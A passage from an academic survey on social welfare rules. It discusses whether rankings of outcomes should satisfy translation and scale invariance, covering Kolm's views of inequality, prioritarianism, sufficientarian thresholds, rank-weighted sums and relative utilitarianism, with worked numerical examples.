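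For example, let the worse off of two people have a weight of 0.6 and the better off 0.4, and let each unit of welfare below 0.3 count three times. This rule ranks (0.4, 0.7) above (0.5, 0.5), by 1.12 to 1.10. When everyone's welfare halves, it ranks (0.25, 0.25) above (0.2, 0.35), by 0.75 to 0.74. Like the threshold rule, it reverses its ranking, but it counts every gain and is continuous. Sakamoto shows that over any finite set of utilities such rules can closely imitate absolute priority for the worst off, or for everyone below a poverty line. The conclusion that rival theories of justice differ only in how strongly they weigh inequality and poverty seems too quick, since two theories can approximate the same formula and still rest on different reasons.

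Sakamoto concedes in a footnote that applying the axioms within one scale is mathematically equivalent to treating every utility number as meaningful. A defender of invariance may object that this seems to give welfare a natural unit. Nebel replies that radioactive atoms have a fixed half-life, but this does not give time a natural unit, since physicists could just as well state the time in which the number of atoms falls to a third. Similarly, the Kolm–Pollak rule with λ = 0.4 can be rewritten with 2 in place of e and a constant of about 0.577. Neither constant marks a special level of welfare. The constant belongs to the law that connects people's welfare with the value of the outcome, and the scale of welfare remains as arbitrary as before.

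### What could bring the axioms back

Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, replaces utility numbers with values, the degrees to which things are good for people, much as one might reason about masses without choosing kilograms. The theorist states directly which relations between values make sense, for example that they have an order or that the gaps between them have sizes. There are no numbers to relabel, so if everyone moves up by an equal gap, their lives have improved.

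Even if only the order of values is meaningful, a rule can pick one level, count the people above it, and break ties in favour of the worst off. With the level at 0.3, B beats A because three people are above it instead of two. Economists would normally require such a ranking to survive any change that preserves the order of values. This one may not, because such a change can move people above the level, but the rule still uses only order. Nebel compares it to a collector who wants only minerals above a certain hardness on the Mohs scale, which is purely ordinal.

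Restoring the axioms requires a further principle, which Nebel calls Automorphism Invariance. Under this principle, a change in people's welfare that preserves every meaningful relation between values must not change the ranking. Where only ratios of differences are meaningful, common shifts and common scalings preserve every such relation, so both axioms follow.

One argument for the principle is that nobody could detect a common shift, since we judge how well off people are by comparing them with other people and other outcomes. Rankings that depended on the shift would then be unknowable. Nebel replies that some may be, but that we could still know many others, for instance where strong Pareto settles them. A bolder argument is that there is no difference to detect, just as some philosophers deny that everything could have had twice its actual mass. But physicists can call a doubling of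 all masses undetectable only because they already know the laws, whereas in ethics people disagree about the laws. If the correct rule ranks outcomes differently after a common shift, our judgements about the outcomes are evidence of whether the shift has occurred. Nebel grants that a theory without special levels is simpler, which counts in its favour when other things are equal.

Automorphism Invariance may have no effect on a bounded scale. Nebel assumes that there is no limit to how good or bad things can be for people. If there is instead a worst and a best possible life, then, as with relabelling when both ends have meaning, the only transformation that preserves every meaningful relation is the one that leaves every value unchanged. Automorphism Invariance then implies neither translation invariance nor homogeneity. It supports these axioms on the scale from 0 to 1 only if 0 and 1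 are goalposts inside an unlimited range.

### Adding without invariance

One can argue for adding up welfare without the invariance axioms. Suppose that gains and losses are comparable between people but levels are not. *Ethics without numbers* introduces a condition, Interval Anonymity, under which the ranking of two outcomes depends on the sizes of the gains and losses and not on who has them. Nebel proves that only the utilitarian sum satisfies both this condition and strong Pareto.

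The proof for A and B is short. B differs from A by a transfer of 0.2 from the second person to the first and a loss of 0.1 for the third. Reversing the transfer also gives one person 0.2 and takes 0.2 from another, so by Interval Anonymity the transfer is an improvement exactly if its reversal is. They cannot both be improvements, so the transfer makes the outcome neither better nor worse. The third person's loss then makes B worse than A by strong Pareto, which agrees with the comparison of totals.

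Nebel thinks this gives utilitarianism little support, because Interval Anonymity is so close to the conclusion. That seems right, since anyone who thinks it matters whether a gain of 0.2 goes to a person at 0.2 or to a person at 0.6 will immediately reject the condition.

In *Extensive measurement in social choice*, Nebel assumes that welfare can be added much as lengths are added by laying rods end to end. Histories of a society can follow one another, and a person's welfare in the combined history is the sum of their welfare in its parts. Nebel also assumes that society's ranking of histories has the same structure, so that if a is better than b, then c followed by a is better than c followed by b. With weak Pareto, anonymity, full comparisons between people and a condition that excludes irrelevant information, the only remaining rule is classical utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by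 total welfare even when their populations differ. Nebel derives invariance to changes of unit from these assumptions instead of imposing it. Without comparisons between people, the corresponding assumptions make society's ranking match that of a single person.

The minimum violates the contentious assumption, the one about society's ranking, because a shared past can reverse its ranking. It ranks (0.3, 0.3) above (0.2, 0.6), but if both follow a period in which the two people had 0.3 and 0, the combined histories are (0.6, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.6), and it ranks the second higher. Nebel suggests that the past should not matter except through its effects on people now and in the future. An egalitarian will answer that the second person has had a bad start and should now have priority. The assumption also fits poorly with a scale that has a ceiling, since two good histories in a row could add up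 to more than 1.

Welfare may not combine in this way. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, examines proposals for combining parts of a life, whole lives, and the basic propositions that make lives good or bad, and finds that each proposal involves highly controversial commitments about the good.

### Where a constant comes from

A defender of the axioms can accept that units need converting and still ask why the threshold is 0.3 and not 0.25. The question does not arise for the utilitarian sum or the minimum. Nebel replies that physicists include the gravitational constant because the law of gravitation needs it, and nobody rejects the law for that reason. If the most attractive welfare rule needs a constant, that may be reason enough to accept one. Besides, many theorists already give moral weight to one level of welfare, the one at which a life becomes worth living, and it is hard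 to see why there could be only one such level. But Nebel objects to a rule that picks one arbitrary utility function for each person and adds up the results, because it would in effect have as many special levels as there are values and could hardly express anything morally important.

The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks. Nebel partly concedes this, admitting that we cannot be as confident of any welfare rule as we are of a physical law. Physicists can measure the gravitational constant in many independent ways, whereas for a poverty line we have only judgements about cases, and people disagree about those. A threshold of 0.3 on an index with arbitrary goalposts does not identify an amount of welfare until someone describes the life at that level, say one with just enough food and shelter. If 0 and 1 are the worst and best possible lives, 0.3 does identify an amount, three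 tenths of the way from one to the other, but that is no reason to put the poverty line there.

Judgements about cases can at least determine a constant. Suppose an observer accepts the Kolm–Pollak rule and finds (0.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.4) equally good. Then λ must be about 0.416, which determines the ranking of every other pair of outcomes. The observer can check those rankings and, if some are unacceptable, revise the judgement or abandon the rule. But if asked why λ should be 0.416, the observer can only repeat that the two outcomes seemed equally good.

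## The view that the axioms are judgements about fair gains

An observer who defends a value of λ by pointing to two outcomes that seem equally good is judging who should gain and who should lose, and the two axioms can rest on judgements of the same kind. On this view, the welfare scale stays fixed and the transformations represent real changes in people's lives. Translation invariance then means that the better of two outcomes stays better if everybody's welfare rises by the same amount in both, and scale invariance means the same for proportional changes. The argument from relabelling cannot establish claims this strong, so a defender has to show that they are plausible as claims about fairness.

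### Kolm's two views of inequality

After the French general strike of 1968, the Grenelle agreements raised all pay by 13 per cent. A worker on 600 francs a month would have received 78 francs more, and a manager on 6,000 would have received 780 more. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm recalled in 1976 that many low-paid workers felt cheated because they thought inequality had grown. The usual inequality statistics would not have changed, since the ratio between any two incomes was the same as before.

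Kolm distinguished the relative view, that inequality stays the same when all incomes change in the same proportion, from the absolute view, that it stays the same when all incomes change by the same amount. He called relative measures "rightist" and absolute ones "leftist". These labels fit a growing economy, where equal percentage gains give most of the money to the rich, but they fit badly when incomes fall. Subramanian (2016), in *Inequality, Poverty, Two Invariance Conditions, and a Product Rule*, points out that an absolute measure assigns the same inequality to two people with 1 million and 2 million as to two people with nothing and 1 million, though only the second pair includes someone destitute.

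Both examples are somewhat less convincing when the numbers measure welfare instead of money. A million does far more for someone with nothing than for someone who already has a million, and utilities take this into account. Similarly, 780 francs may have improved the manager's life no more than 78 francs improved the worker's. A gap of 0.4 in utility is the same gap in welfare wherever it occurs on the scale. The absolute view then requires only that equal differences in welfare are equally regrettable.

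### What inequality costs

The equal equivalent lets us express Kolm's views numerically. In an equal society, it equals the mean. In an unequal one, a rule that favours equality puts it below the mean, and the difference is the welfare lost to inequality. The absolute index of inequality is this difference, and the relative index is this difference divided by the mean.

| Rule | Absolute index, A | Absolute index, B | Relative index, A | Relative index, B |
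|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank-weighted sum | 0.083 | 0.033 | 0.167 | 0.071 |
| Product | 0.062 | 0.009 | 0.124 | 0.019 |
| Minimum | 0.300 | 0.067 | 0.600 | 0.143 |

A has a mean of 0.5 and, under the rank-weighted sum, an equal equivalent of 0.417. Society would therefore give up as much as a sixth of average utility (0.083) to have everyone equally well off.

If a rule is translation invariant, adding c to everyone's utility adds c to both the mean and the equal equivalent, so the absolute index does not change. If it is scale invariant, multiplying everyone's utility by k multiplies both by k, so the relative index does not change. Blackorby and Donaldson (1980), in *Ethical Indices for the Measurement of Poverty*, matched every scale-invariant rule with one relative poverty index and every translation-invariant rule with one absolute poverty index, extending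 to poverty a matching they also worked out for inequality.

Adding 0.3 to everyone's utility in A leaves the absolute index for the rank-weighted sum at 0.083, while the relative index falls to 0.104. For the product, which is not translation invariant, the absolute index falls from 0.062 to 0.034. Inequality of the same size therefore causes a smaller loss under the product rule when everyone is better off.

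Homogeneity also restricts the number F that represents a scale-invariant ranking. If everyone's utility halves, F must halve too. If the equal equivalent of u is w, then F(u) equals F(w, ..., w), which by homogeneity is w times F(1, ..., 1), so F must be the equal equivalent multiplied by a constant. The utilitarian total for three people, for example, is three times the mean. If the constant is 1, an equal society at 0.5 has a welfare of 0.5, and welfare has the same unit as utility. Homogeneity also makes percentage comparisons of welfare meaningful. Under the rank-weighted sum, welfare is 4 per cent higher in B than in A, and this remains true if everyone's utility halves in both.

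Ebert (1997), in *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare*, proposes a variant of the relative index that divides the loss by the equal equivalent instead of the mean. Under the rank-weighted sum, this index is 0.2 for A, because A's mean is a fifth higher than 0.417, the mean at which an equal society would have the same welfare. The two indices always agree on which outcome is more unequal.

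### A gap of 0.4 near the bottom and near the top

Suppose two people have utilities (0.1, 0.5). Adding 0.4 to each gives (0.5, 0.9) and preserves the gap between them, while doubling each gives (0.2, 1.0) and preserves the ratio. The table gives the absolute index under three rules: the product, the Kolm–Pollak rule with λ at 0.4, and a rank-weighted sum with weights of 2/3 for the worse off and 1/3 for the better off.

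| Outcome | Product | Kolm–Pollak | Rank-weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.5) | 0.076 | 0.048 | 0.067 |
| (0.5, 0.9) | 0.029 | 0.048 | 0.067 |
| (0.2, 1.0) | 0.153 | 0.174 | 0.133 |

Under the product, the loss shrinks when both people gain 0.4. It doubles when their utilities double, so it remains 25 per cent of the mean. Under the Kolm–Pollak rule, the loss stays the same when both gain 0.4, but doubling their utilities multiplies it by 3.6. Only under the rank-weighted sum is the loss unchanged by the common gain and doubled when utilities double.

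Suppose a policy takes 0.2 from the better-off person but only 0.12 reaches the worse-off one. Starting from (0.1, 0.5), it leads to (0.22, 0.3). Starting from (0.5, 0.9), it leads to (0.62, 0.7). Under the product rule, the policy makes things better in the first case, because the product rises from 0.05 to 0.066, and worse in the second, because the product falls from 0.45 to 0.434. Translation invariance requires the same verdict in both. Its defender can argue that the stakes are identical, since one person gains 0.12, the other loses 0.2, and the gainer starts 0.4 behind. Opponents reply that someone at 0.1 may be hungry or in constant pain, whereas someone at 0.5 is not, and that this justifies tolerating more waste in the first case.

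Scale invariance also has a hard case. The relative view counts (0, 0.01) and (0, 1) as equally unequal, although the two lives are almost equally bad in the first, while the second contains the worst and best lives on the scale. Subramanian uses such pairs to argue that relative measures conflict with a plausible condition, that inequality between two people rises when the richer one gains. This is a stronger objection to the relative index than to scale invariance of the welfare ranking. For example, the rule that adds the square roots of utilities is scale invariant. Under this rule, the loss from inequality is half the mean in both outcomes, which is 0.0025 in the first and 0.25 in the second. The ranking can therefore treat the second inequality as a hundred times worse.

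Subramanian also argues that absolute measures have trouble with continuity, because they must assign (0, 1) and (99, 100) the same inequality, even though (99, 100) hardly differs from the perfectly equal (100, 100). But an absolute measure can be continuous. The standard deviation is, and it equals 0.5 for both unequal pairs and 0 for the equal one. The argument relies on the idea that owning everything differs from owning 1 per cent more than someone else. That idea concerns shares of income and is less compelling for welfare.

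Ebert reports that several questionnaire studies of attitudes to inequality found support for the relative view, the absolute view and positions in between, so surveys do not settle the matter. Some respondents' views also depended on the level of income. They might favour the relative view for low incomes and the absolute view for high incomes, or the reverse. People who switch in this way do not hold either axiom as a general principle.

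### Priority for people who are badly off

The most serious objection comes from prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Derek Parfit made the view prominent in a 1991 lecture, using a case from Thomas Nagel. A family can move to the city, where an ill child can get treatment, or to a suburb, where a healthy child would flourish. Parfit's numbers for the healthy and the ill child, divided by 25 to fit the interval, are (0.8, 0.4) in the city and (1.0, 0.36) in the suburb. The suburb has the higher total, but a prioritarian may choose the city because the ill child's smaller gain matters more.

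In the standard form, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), a prioritarian applies an increasing, strictly concave function to each person's utility and adds the results, so equal gains count for less the better off a person is. The product rule is of this type, since it ranks positive utilities as the sum of their logarithms does. It gives only moderate priority to the ill child and ranks the suburb above the city, by 0.36 to 0.32. If both children were worse off by 0.3 in either place, it would rank the city higher, by 0.05 to 0.042, a reversal like the one between A and B.

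Every prioritarian of this standard type must reject at least one of the axioms. Roberts showed, by halving utilities and then adding a constant, that the two axioms together require society to trade one person's loss against another's gain at the same rate however wide the gap between the two people. So at any given mean, halving the gap must halve the welfare loss from inequality.

With a strictly concave function, the loss from inequality per unit of gap shrinks towards zero as the gap shrinks, whereas the axioms require it to be constant. With a mean of 0.5, for example, the product rule loses 0.2 to a gap of 0.8, 0.042 to a gap of 0.4, 0.010 to a gap of 0.2 and 0.0025 to a gap of 0.1. Halving a small gap cuts the loss to about a quarter, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short interval, and inequality causes no loss along a straight line. The loss per unit of gap can therefore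 be constant only if it is zero throughout, in which case the function is a straight line and the rule is the utilitarian sum. Corners in the curve do not change this, since a concave function is smooth at almost every level.

Prioritarians may also dislike talk of a "cost of inequality". If the second and third people in A fall to 0.2, inequality vanishes, and someone who thinks inequality bad in itself must admit that the outcome has become better in one respect. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection. A prioritarian sees no improvement, because nobody has gained. Yet egalitarians and prioritarians can both justify the same ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, any continuous ranking that treats people impartially, favours gains that harm nobody and approves of transfers from the better off to the worse off can be written as total welfare minus some measure of inequality.

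For prioritarians, the axioms are therefore claims about how quickly the moral weight of a benefit declines as the recipient becomes better off. Under the Kolm–Pollak rule with λ at 0.4, a small benefit to a person at 0.1 counts 2.7 times as much as the same benefit to a person at 0.5, and the ratio is the same for people at 0.5 and 0.9. Under the product rule, the two ratios are 5 and 1.8. Parfit compared the badly off to people at high altitudes, who find it hard to breathe whether or not anyone else is lower down. Both rules fit this comparison, because each person's weight depends only on that person's own level. Accepting the priority view is therefore not enough to choose between the axioms.

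### Having enough

Some philosophers, among them Harry Frankfurt, hold that what matters is whether people have enough. Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022), in *Sufficientarianism*, study a simple version of this view on a scale from 0 to 1, where an outcome is better if more people reach a threshold. With the threshold at 0.3, B beats A, as it does when Nebel counts the people above that level. If everyone's utility halves, A becomes (0.1, 0.3, 0.35) and B becomes (0.2, 0.2, 0.3), so A wins by two to one, which violates homogeneity. If everyone instead gains 0.1, all three people reach the threshold in both outcomes, so the outcomes tie, which violates translation invariance.

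Alcantud and colleagues do not assume the rule. They derive it from four conditions on a complete and transitive ranking:

- A gain for anyone, with no loss to others, never makes an outcome worse.
- People who are equally well off in two outcomes do not affect how those outcomes rank.
- There is a level between 0 and 1 such that everyone's having it beats any outcome in which one person is below it and the others are all equally well off.
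- If one outcome is better than another, raising a person to 1 in the better outcome cannot make it the worse one, whatever happens to that person in the other.

The last condition allows only one threshold. Suppose there were two, at 0.3 and 0.6. Then (0.3, 0.3) would be better than (0.6, 0). Raising the second person to 1 in the first outcome and to 0.6 in the second could not reverse the ranking, so (0.3, 1) would be at least as good as (0.6, 0.6). But the threshold at 0.6 implies that (0.6, 0.6) is better. Translation invariance is incompatible with these conditions, because shifting a threshold at 0.3 up by 0.1 would create another at 0.4.

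The headcount is a harsh rule. With a threshold of 1/2, it ranks (5/8, 0) above (3/8, 1/4), although a transfer of 1/4 to the worse-off person turns the first outcome into the second. Once everyone reaches the threshold, further gains make no difference, so with a threshold of 0.3 it ranks (0.3, 0.3) and (1, 1) equally. Alcantud and colleagues say they aim to expose what the view involves, not to defend it, and that readers who reject one of the conditions should reject the rule.

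But milder versions also conflict with the axioms, for the same reason as Morreau and Weymark's threshold rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes one that gives absolute priority to people below the threshold, favours the worse off among them, and adds up welfare above it. The same conflict arises for anyone who gives moral significance to a level strictly inside the interval, since common gains and proportional changes can carry people across it. A defender of the axioms has to deny that any such level matters, which is hard for someone who thinks hunger is especially urgent.

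### Keeping one axiom

A prioritarian without a threshold can give up one axiom and keep the other. Ebert shows that, among rules that add up a function of each person's utility and favour transfers to the worse off, only the Kolm–Pollak rules satisfy translation invariance and only the Atkinson rules satisfy scale invariance. The Atkinson rules add up u^δ/δ for some δ below 1, or log u when δ is 0. Setting δ to 0 gives the product, and setting it to 1/2 gives the square-root rule.

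Most prioritarians who need a formula choose an Atkinson rule. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, note that this requires a ratio scale of well-being, which has a meaningful zero. A scale that starts at the worst possible life meets this requirement. The Atkinson rules also fit the judgement that inequality matters more near the bottom. Their weakness is at the very bottom of the scale. If δ is 0 or less, the equal equivalent of (0, 1) is 0, so raising one person from the worst possible life to the best has no value while the other remains at 0. With δ at 1/2, the equal equivalent is 0.25, which seems more reasonable. But every Atkinson rule gives a person at 0.01 the same priority over a person at 0.05 as a person at 0.2 has over a person at 1, even though the first two lives are almost equally bad.

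Kolm–Pollak rules avoid that result. When λ is 0.4, the weights on people at 0.01 and 0.05 differ by only 10 per cent. But these rules must treat the leaky transfer the same way at the bottom and near the top. Which axiom to keep therefore depends on whether one thinks it worse to exaggerate small differences among the badly off or to ignore how well off everyone is.

### Between the absolute and the relative view

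Subramanian recommends a compromise proposed by Manfred Krtscha in 1994. On Krtscha's view, inequality stays constant if income grows one rupee at a time, with half of each rupee shared in proportion to what people already have and the other half shared equally. The matching index is the variance divided by the mean, which equals the standard deviation, an absolute measure, multiplied by the coefficient of variation, a relative one. If average utility rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the outcome that is as unequal as (0.1, 0.5) is (0.4, 0.8) on the absolute view, (0.2, 1.0) on the relative view and about (0.32, 0.88) on Krtscha's.

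Krtscha's index is a compromise about inequality, but it does not lead to a compromise between the axioms. The index doubles when all utilities double, so subtracting a fixed fraction of it from the mean gives a homogeneous welfare measure. Like the product, this measure satisfies scale invariance and violates translation invariance.

Ebert describes a compromise between the relative and absolute views that changes the axioms. It treats inequality as unchanged when everyone's distance from a fixed point below 0 changes in the same proportion. If the point is −0.3, the distances in (0.1, 0.5) are 0.4 and 0.8. Multiplying them by 1.5 gives 0.6 and 1.2, so (0.3, 0.9) is as unequal as (0.1, 0.5). A point at 0 gives the relative view, and moving the point further down brings the compromise closer to the absolute view. Ebert proves that every concept of inequality built on linear changes, except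 the absolute view, has a fixed point. Points above 0 give what Ebert calls "ultra-rightist" views, which few people are likely to share. If the point is 0.1, (0.2, 0.4) is only as unequal as (0.3, 0.7).

A welfare rule built on a point below 0, such as −0.3, satisfies neither axiom, although its violations are less severe than those of a threshold rule. The choice of point also needs a justification. If 0 is the worst possible life, nobody could live at −0.3, and the number only sets how much the compromise draws on each view. If 0 is just a minimum chosen by the analyst, a lower point might have a meaning of its own.

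### Priority by rank

The remaining reply is to keep both axioms and give people extra weight based on their rank rather than their level of welfare. Adding the same amount to everyone's welfare, or multiplying everyone's welfare by the same positive number, never changes who is worse off than whom, so a rank-weighted sum satisfies both axioms. Ebert adds that such rules are compatible with every linear concept of inequality, so an observer can choose the weights and the concept separately.

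The philosopher Lara Buchak gives a reason to choose them. She argues that an impartial judge, who imagines having an equal chance of being each person in society, should give extra weight to the possibility of ending up badly off. In her theory of choice under risk, this leads to a rank-weighted sum.

This view violates separability, because a person whose own utility does not change can still affect the weights on other people's gains and losses, even if that person lived in ancient Egypt. Parfit objected to a related view on the grounds that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether to have children, and it seems no more relevant to what people alive today are owed. Even someone who values equality as a relation between people will find it hard to explain why people in distant societies should affect these weights.

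Weighting gains by rank also leaves out the urgency that makes priority attractive to many people. A gain to the worst off counts three times as much as the same gain to the best off, whether the three people are at 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 or at 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09.

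## The view that each person's scale should be normalised and then added

To weight people by rank, an observer must know who is worse off than whom. An observer who cannot compare one person's utility with another's might instead rescale each person's utilities so that their worst option is 0 and their best is 1, then add up the results. Economists call this rule relative utilitarianism. Rescaling puts every utility between 0 and 1, so the rule needs no assumption about a worst or best possible life.

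### Worst option at 0, best option at 1

Normalising a person's utilities means subtracting the lowest from each of them and dividing by the gap between the highest and the lowest. Someone who values three options at 10, 6 and 0 ends up with 1, 0.6 and 0. Doubling the original numbers and adding 5 gives 25, 17 and 5, which also normalise to 1, 0.6 and 0. Changing each person's origin and unit separately therefore doesn't affect the rule, and this is the relabelling that leaves an observer with the least information. Anyone who is indifferent between all the options gets 0 for each and has no influence.

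The raw numbers usually come from preferences between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if a person's preferences meet a few consistency conditions, they can be represented by utilities whose expected value ranks all gambles, and only the zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary. A normalised utility of 0.6 then means that the person finds the option as good as a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of their best option and a 40 per cent chance of their worst. In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) define the strength of a preference as the difference between two such probabilities.

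The rule is the utilitarian sum of the normalised numbers, and as a function of those numbers it satisfies both translation invariance and scale invariance. But if everyone's raw utilities halve in every option, the normalised numbers and their total stay the same, whereas homogeneity would require the total to halve. The total stays the same even if the halving is a real loss of welfare, because it measures only how well an option does compared with the other options.

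### An option that nobody prefers

Suppose persons 1 and 2 each value x, y and z at 10, 6 and 0, and person 3 values them at 0, 1 and 0.

| Option | Raw utilities | Normalised over x and y | Total | Normalised over x, y and z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | (10, 10, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| y | (6, 6, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | (0.6, 0.6, 1) | 2.2 |
| z | (0, 0, 0) | | | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

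Nobody prefers z to x, but adding z puts y ahead of x. Persons 1 and 2 find z so bad that it widens the range of their raw utilities from 4 to 10. Their gain from y to x, which used to be their whole range, is now worth only 0.4 to each of them, while person 3's gain from x to y is still worth 1.

This violates one of the assumptions behind welfarism, that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's utilities in those two. Arrow's version of the condition is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2026) reports that Arrow discussed the 0–1 rule in 1951 and called it "extremely unsatisfactory" because options like z can affect its rankings.

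Gonczarowski and Segev avoid this by normalising over the Pareto frontier, the options and gambles from which nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. In the example, the frontier consists of x, y and the gambles between them. The raw utilities of persons 1 and 2 on the frontier run from 6 to 10 whether or not z is available, so x wins by 2 to 1. But the normalised utilities are no longer bounded by 0 and 1, since z is now worth −1.5 to each of persons 1 and 2.

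Options on the frontier can still reverse the ranking. Replace z with an option w that persons 1 and 2 value at 0 and person 3 at 1.1. This option is on the frontier because it is person 3's favourite, and it stretches the other two people's scales as z did. The totals are 2 for x and 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.91 = 2.11 for y, so y again ranks above x.

A rule that ignored all other options when ranking x and y would run into Arrow's theorem again, because each person's origin and unit are arbitrary. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) begins with a quotation explaining that, to tell whether one person prefers x to y more strongly than another prefers y to x, we need to know how both people compare x and y with other options.

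*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives an example in which one person has utility 1 for option f and 0 for g, another has the reverse, and both have utility α for h. Arrow's condition requires the same ranking of f, g and h for every α between 0 and 1. Yet h seems the worst option if α is close to 0 and the best if it is close to 1. Relative utilitarianism gives f and g a total of 1 each and h a total of 2α, so h is best if α is above one half.

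### Why everyone gets the same weight

Harsanyi (1955) proved that if individuals and society all rank gambles by expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, point out that a planner could give almost no weight to people with "bad taste", or extra weight to people whose preferences are unusual. Relative utilitarianism requires equal weights on the normalised utilities, and several theorems derive equal weights from further axioms.

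Dhillon and Mertens use weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. The main change is that society may take account of how strongly people prefer one option to another, and must ignore only their views about redundant options. An option is redundant if there is a gamble over the other options that everyone finds exactly as good. If x and y are the other options, one with raw utilities of (8, 8, 0.5) is redundant, because everyone finds it as good as tossing a coin between x and y. Option z is not redundant, because person 1 finds every gamble between x and y better than z. Their other axioms include anonymity, continuity, and a weak condition that society's preferences respond in the right direction to those of individuals. Börgers and Choo note that without continuity, a person's weight could depend on how many other people have the same preferences.

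Börgers and Choo derive the same rule more simply. For any two people, they ask how much of one person's chance of getting their best option a planner would give up to raise the other's chance by a given amount. Their separability axiom makes this rate depend only on those two people's preferences, which excludes extra weight for being unusual. Their invariance axiom keeps the rate the same when people change their minds only about redundant options. If enough different preferences are possible, each person's weight must then be constant, which excludes penalties for bad taste. Anonymity makes the constants equal. The proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, and it leaves out some combinations of preferences. They intend the axioms to describe how a planner might choose, and do not defend them as ethical principles.

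Edi Karni's 1998 characterisation, which Karni and Weymark explain, starts from levels of utility. Karni assumes that a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of one's best option and a 30 per cent chance of one's worst is equally good for everyone, and that the same holds for any other probability. Suppose one arrangement gives Ann a 70 per cent chance of her best option and Ben a 40 per cent chance of his, another swaps the percentages, and nobody else is affected. Karni requires an impartial observer to be indifferent between the two.

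Uzi Segal's "Let's Agree That All Dictatorships Are Equally Bad" (2000) characterises this view for the division of a bundle of resources. If one person gets everything, that person is at 1 and all the others are at 0, so the weighted total equals that person's weight. The article's main idea is that all such dictatorships are equally bad, which implies that the weights must be equal.

In Karni and Weymark's own theorem, society must be indifferent between two options if one person prefers the first exactly as strongly as another prefers the second and nobody else prefers either. Suppose Ann's utility is 0.3 higher in the first option and Ben's is 0.3 higher in the second. Under Harsanyi's theorem, the difference in social utility is 0.3 times Ann's weight minus 0.3 times Ben's, which is zero only if the weights are equal.

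The last three results depend on the judgement that moving one person from their worst option to their best is worth as much as doing the same for anyone else. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this treats people as if they had equal capacities for well-being even if they do not. Like the economist Lionel Robbins, they regard it as an ethical principle and not a scientific finding. They concede that one could measure strength of preference differently, for example by the cube of their measure, and that the arguments for their choice are contentious.

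Harsanyi's assumption that society ranks gambles by expected utility is also open to dispute. Suppose that either Ann or Ben can have a benefit that would take its recipient from 0 to 1. Tossing a coin for it gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, so the total is 1, the same as if one of them received the benefit directly. Anyone who thinks the toss is fairer than giving the benefit directly to Ann or Ben has to reject the assumption. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use a similar example to prove that no planner who ranks gambles by expected utility can always agree with Nash's bargaining solution. They take this as a reason to reject Nash's solution, but a defender of fair lotteries could equally take it as a reason to reject the assumption.

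### The menu or everything possible

Peitler and Schlag also examine which options should set the ends of each person's scale. These could be the options on the menu, meaning those society can choose from now, or every option that could arise in the setting, whether or not it is available now. They trace the choice to two restrictions in Arrow's framework. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, as they state it, prevents people's preferences about options outside the menu from affecting how society ranks the options on it. Menu independence requires the ranking of two options to stay the same when other options leave the menu. No rule satisfies both restrictions along with anonymity, strong Pareto and expected utility for society.

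Each of their two theorems keeps one restriction and relaxes the other, using the notion of a comparable option. An option is comparable to a set of others if each person finds it as good as some gamble over them. The gamble may differ from person to person. For example, an option with raw utilities of (7, 7, 0.9) is comparable to x and y, because persons 1 and 2 find it as good as a 25 per cent chance of x and a 75 per cent chance of y, and person 3 finds it as good as a 10 per cent chance of x and a 90 per cent chance of y. The option is not redundant, because no single gamble over x and y is as good as it for all three people.

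| | Normalising over the menu | Normalising over all possible options |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction kept in full | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Menu independence |
| Restriction relaxed | Menu independence, which now covers only the removal of comparable options | Independence of irrelevant alternatives, which now covers only preferences about comparable options |
| x and y in the example, with z possible but not on the menu | x wins by 2 to 1 | y wins by 2.2 to 2 |

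Both theorems require at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people, or ten for three people. With 2n or fewer, other rules also satisfy the axioms. The proofs use options that are best for one person and worst for everybody else. Society must be indifferent between such options, so the weights must be equal, as in Segal's result. Here, however, the indifference follows from anonymity and the other axioms.

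Peitler and Schlag borrow an example that shows why it matters which options are used for normalising. Under option x, four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Normalising over these two options gives x a total of 4 and y a total of 1, so the four extra toys outweigh the child's life. If the possible options also include some in which one of the first four children dies, their scales extend down to death. Losing one toy then barely lowers each of their scores, and y has a total of nearly 5 against 4 for x.

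Normalising over the menu can also produce cycles. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) gives an example about rival moral theories that also works for people. Of ten people, four rank C above B above A, three rank A above C above B, and three rank B above A above C. With only two options on the menu, each person gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other, so the rule reduces to majority voting. B beats A by 7 to 3, C beats B by 7 to 3, and A beats C by 6 to 4. Normalising over all three options removes the cycle. If everyone places the middle option at 0.5, the totals are 5.5 for C, 5 for B and 4.5 for A.

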